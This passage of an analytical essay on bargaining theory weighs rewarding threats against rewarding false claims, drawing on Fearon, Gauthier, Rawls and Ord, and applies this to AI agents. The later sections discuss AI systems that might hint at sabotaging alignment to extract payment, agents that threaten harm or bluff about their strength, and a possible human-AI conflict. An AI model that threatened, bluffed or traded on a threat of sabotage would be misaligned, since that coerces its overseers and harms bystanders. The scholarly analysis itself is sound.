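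B would want to announce that a war would cost it only 10 even if the true figure were 30, because being believed would raise its share from 20 to 40. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement, and the chance of war remains one half. Fearon proves more generally that if announcements are free and A doesn't choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says. A determined B suffers because a bluffing B would say the same thing, just as an honest creditor in the estate game can't show that its claim is true.

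B can make its statement more convincing by acting on it, for instance by mobilising troops or signing an alliance, but only if a less determined state would be unwilling to do the same. Steps that create a real risk of war easily meet this condition, so proving one's resolve can make war more likely. A creditor, however, can prove a debt with a signed contract without endangering anyone.

A state that exaggerates its strength is misstating its disagreement point, not what anyone owes it, so Fearon's argument doesn't show that exaggerating a debt leads to violence. But he notes that economists explain expensive trials in much the same way, by the private information each side has about the strength of its case. A plaintiff who overstates a case to a sceptical defendant can cause a trial that a settlement would have avoided.

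A claim can also lead to a threat if the other side refuses it. Iraq demanded a larger oil quota and warned that it might leave OPEC. A creditor who can appeal to a court has less need to make threats.

Misrepresentation doesn't make a fight inevitable. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the example above, the same demand leads to peace half the time. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states may be unable to commit to a deal both prefer, so even perfect honesty wouldn't prevent every war. A state that expects its rival to grow stronger might attack now, even if both agree on the present balance of power, because the rival can't credibly promise not to demand more later.

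### What each side would have without a deal

To stop rewarding threats, an arbitrator has to decide which disagreement point to use. Philosophers disagree about this because some theories of justice treat society's rules as a bargain whose terms depend on what people would have without it.

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) proposes a starting point for bargaining that excludes every advantage that comes from "bettering oneself through worsening the situation of others". He calls this condition the proviso and derives it from John Locke's requirement that people who take land for themselves leave "enough, and as good" for others. He rejects game theorist John Harsanyi's starting point, the threat point, where both sides carry out their threats. He also rejects economist James Buchanan's, which is the outcome people would reach by each pursuing their own interests without cooperating,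 including whatever they could take or defend by force.

The three starting points give different results when A can leave B 50 worse off. In the table, A and B divide 100, B can't retaliate, and they share the gains from agreement equally. A's share is listed first.

| Starting point | If the act costs A 10 | If the act gains A 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | 70 / 30 | 80 / 20 |
| Buchanan | 50 / 50 | 80 / 20 |
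| Gauthier | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |

Buchanan's starting point excludes the first act because A would have no reason to do it except to put pressure on B. It includes the second act, which is plunder and would benefit A even if there were nothing to negotiate. Harsanyi's starting point rewards both acts, and Gauthier's rewards neither.

The best argument for Buchanan's starting point is that nobody has to accept a deal that is worse than what they could take by force. If plunder would bring A 60, A would turn down Gauthier's 50. Gauthier replies that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable because it depends on things like ideology, entrenched history and unequal technology. If B accepts 20 only because A has better weapons, B has a reason to reopen the deal once it catches up. This gives A a reason to prefer a fairer deal if its advantage is temporary, but not if it expects to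 stay ahead.

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) objects to rewarding a threat advantage even when nobody has made a threat. He discusses the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's example of Matthew, who plays the trumpet, and Luke, who plays the piano, each of whom disturbs the other. Matthew would rather they both played at once than neither, while Luke would rather have silence. This gives Matthew the threat advantage, and Braithwaite's solution awards him 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

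Rawls then makes Luke a violinist and Matthew a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays. Matthew may now play whenever he likes. Rawls comments, "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness."

Matthew's advantage comes entirely from his preferences, which he could fake. A trumpeter who hated the noise as much as Luke did could say he didn't mind it and hope for extra evenings. A rule that rewards threat advantage therefore rewards some lies as well, and an arbitrator would find this lie hard to disprove.

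A rule that rewards power less depends more on accurate claims, so excluding threats also gives the parties a reason to misrepresent the facts. To apply Gauthier's starting point, an arbitrator has to work out what each party would have had if neither had harmed the other. B then gains by exaggerating the harm it has suffered, and A gains by denying it.

Rawls suggests that people agree on how to judge complaints before they know which complaints they will have, so that nobody can tailor the principles to their own case. This would help against both problems, because a party that doesn't yet know whether it will be stronger or have the larger claim has less reason to favour a rule that rewards either. Even after they agree on a principle, though, someone still has to find out whether Matthew really minds the noise.

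Koons (1994) also criticises Gauthier's defence of his baseline, on the grounds that defining fairness is essentially a coordination problem. If that is right, two negotiators who use different baselines could fail to agree even though each is fair by its own standard.

### Payment for not doing harm

People sometimes pay others to stop doing something the payer regards as wrong. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes Victoria, a vegetarian, and Paul, who eats meat but cares about global poverty. Victoria agrees to donate 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian, and both think the world is better as a result.

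The arrangement depends on what Ord calls counterfactual trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and Paul has to trust that she wouldn't have donated anyway. Neither can check this, and even Paul may not know what he would have done in a few years' time.

In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca and Christopher plan to give $1,000 each to opposing campaigns on gun control. Since the donations would cancel out, they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. If Rebecca had always intended to give her $1,000 to Oxfam, then by pretending otherwise she would remove $1,000 from a campaign she opposes and give up nothing.

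Rebecca has misstated what she would do without a deal. Her lie is as easy to make as a false claim, but it works like a threat because Christopher is giving something up to prevent something he considers harmful.

A person might also start doing the harm in order to be paid to stop. Ord imagines someone who thinks animals have no moral value and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to give it up. This is worse than pretending, which does no harm if nobody pays, because the new meat-eater has already bought some of the meat that the payments were meant to stop him from buying. But pretending takes no effort, so more people can try it.

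Ord thinks such incentives could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but he doubts that they would make it harmful overall, because people who believed their offers were doing more harm than good would stop making them. This argument is reasonable for Victoria, who loses little by ending the arrangement, but less reassuring when the payer faces serious harm. B would save 80 by giving in to A's threat, and might do so even if it encouraged A to threaten other people.

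To reduce the risk of pretence, Ord suggests short agreements between friends or people of known character. He doesn't think contract law can help, since the dispute is about something that never happened. Ord's remedies would be hard to apply to AI systems that meet as strangers. DiGiovanni lists several things AI systems might bargain over, including pay for their work and for commitments not to sabotage alignment, the effort to give AI the goals its developers intend. A record could support a claim for work done, but a claim for not sabotaging alignment depends on what the system would otherwise have done. A system that never intended sabotage would gain by hinting that it might.

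### How the two compare for AI agents

An agent that negotiates the price of soap can threaten little worse than walking away, so rewarding its threats does almost no harm, and false statements are the main concern. Rewarding threats becomes a greater concern when an agent controls weapons, money or computer systems that others rely on, because carrying out a failed threat could destroy far more than the parties were dividing.

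Both problems affect outsiders. False claims take money from other claimants, often in amounts too small to notice, as in the Los Angeles County settlement. A threat can harm people who have no connection with the dispute, such as when an agent shuts down a network that thousands of businesses use. A target that pays to protect itself also makes threats against others more attractive.

Threats are usually easier to notice than false claims, because a threat can't work unless its target knows about it, while a false claim works best undetected. A platform that reads its agents' messages could find most explicit threats, though it would struggle with hints and with warnings that might be sincere. Once the platform has found a false claim, it can refuse to pay, but refusing to pay doesn't neutralise a threat unless the platform also controls the means of carrying it out.

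More capable AI makes false evidence and extra claimants easier to produce, but it also makes evidence easier to check, and it is hard to know which effect will be larger. Its effect on threats depends largely on whether agents can inspect each other. If B could read A's program, A could no longer bluff about its resolve, which would remove one of Fearon's causes of conflict. But a real threat would become fully believable, and B would have to choose between 30 and −50 unless it had already committed itself to refusing. Inspection could therefore make threats more profitable.

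If agents can't inspect each other, bluffing may become a bigger problem than it is between states. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers a conflict between humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power. He points out that there is no obvious way to turn a test score into a chance of victory, that there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and that AI systems may behave unexpectedly in new situations. He argues that because people would be so unsure of an AI system's strength, bluffing "may have a larger than usual effect". One of his proposals is to measure AI capabilities more carefully, which amounts to auditing claims about strength.

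Goldstein also expects trouble from rapid growth in AI capabilities, because humans couldn't trust an increasingly powerful AI system to keep a bargain made today. Negotiations between two AI systems might be easier in some respects, especially if they had similar designs and could estimate each other's abilities. But they would have the same problem if one was improving much faster than the other.

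*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two explanations to states racing to build superintelligent AI and considers commitment problems the more serious. That doesn't quite mean threats are worse than lies, because the commitment problem in this case is that states can't bind themselves to keep the peace, whereas a threatener's difficulty is to bind itself to do harm. DiGiovanni doubts that private information would change the most promising remedies, but this is a view about what to work on and doesn't imply that false claims do little damage.

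Rewarding threats looks like the worse mistake when AI agents can do serious harm and have no authority above them. The other side would lose at most what they were bargaining over if a claim were false, but both sides could lose much more if a threat failed. Inflated claims are the bigger problem on a platform that controls the money and can remove anyone who misbehaves, because the platform already limits the harm agents could threaten.

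### What would change the ranking

The cost of honest proof could reverse this. Suppose a rule based on claims keeps everyone honest but uses up 12 out of every 100 on proof, as in the court example. A rule that rewards threats avoids this expense, but loses 160 whenever a threat fails and A carries it out. If that happens in fewer than 7.5 percent of cases, the rule that rewards threats wastes less on average, though it still moves money to whoever can do the most harm.

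The figure is very sensitive to the other assumptions:

| Cost of proof | Loss from a failed threat | Share of cases at which the rules waste equally |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 160 | 7.5% |
| 1.2 | 160 | 0.75% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1% |
| 1.2 | 1,200 | 0.1% |

If AI cut the resources needed to check claims to a tenth, threats would have to fail much less often for a rule that rewards them to be the less wasteful choice. The same would be true if agents could do more damage. Advanced AI could bring about both changes, and both count against rewarding threats. But if agents became better at faking evidence than at detecting fakes, proving a claim would take more resources, which would strengthen the case for rewarding threats.

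The comparison would also change if AI agents could reliably make threats harmless. The surrogate goal in the earlier example reduced the loss in a breakdown from 160 to 109, which would raise the break-even point in the first row from 7.5 to 11 percent. Most of the loss would remain, because A and B would still miss out on the 100 they could have shared.

Finally, inflated claims would be more dangerous if agents treated them as demands and refused to accept less. Two agents that each insisted on 60 out of 100 would get nothing, even if neither had threatened harm. A court's power to reduce the claims would help only if the agents had agreed beforehand to accept its decision.
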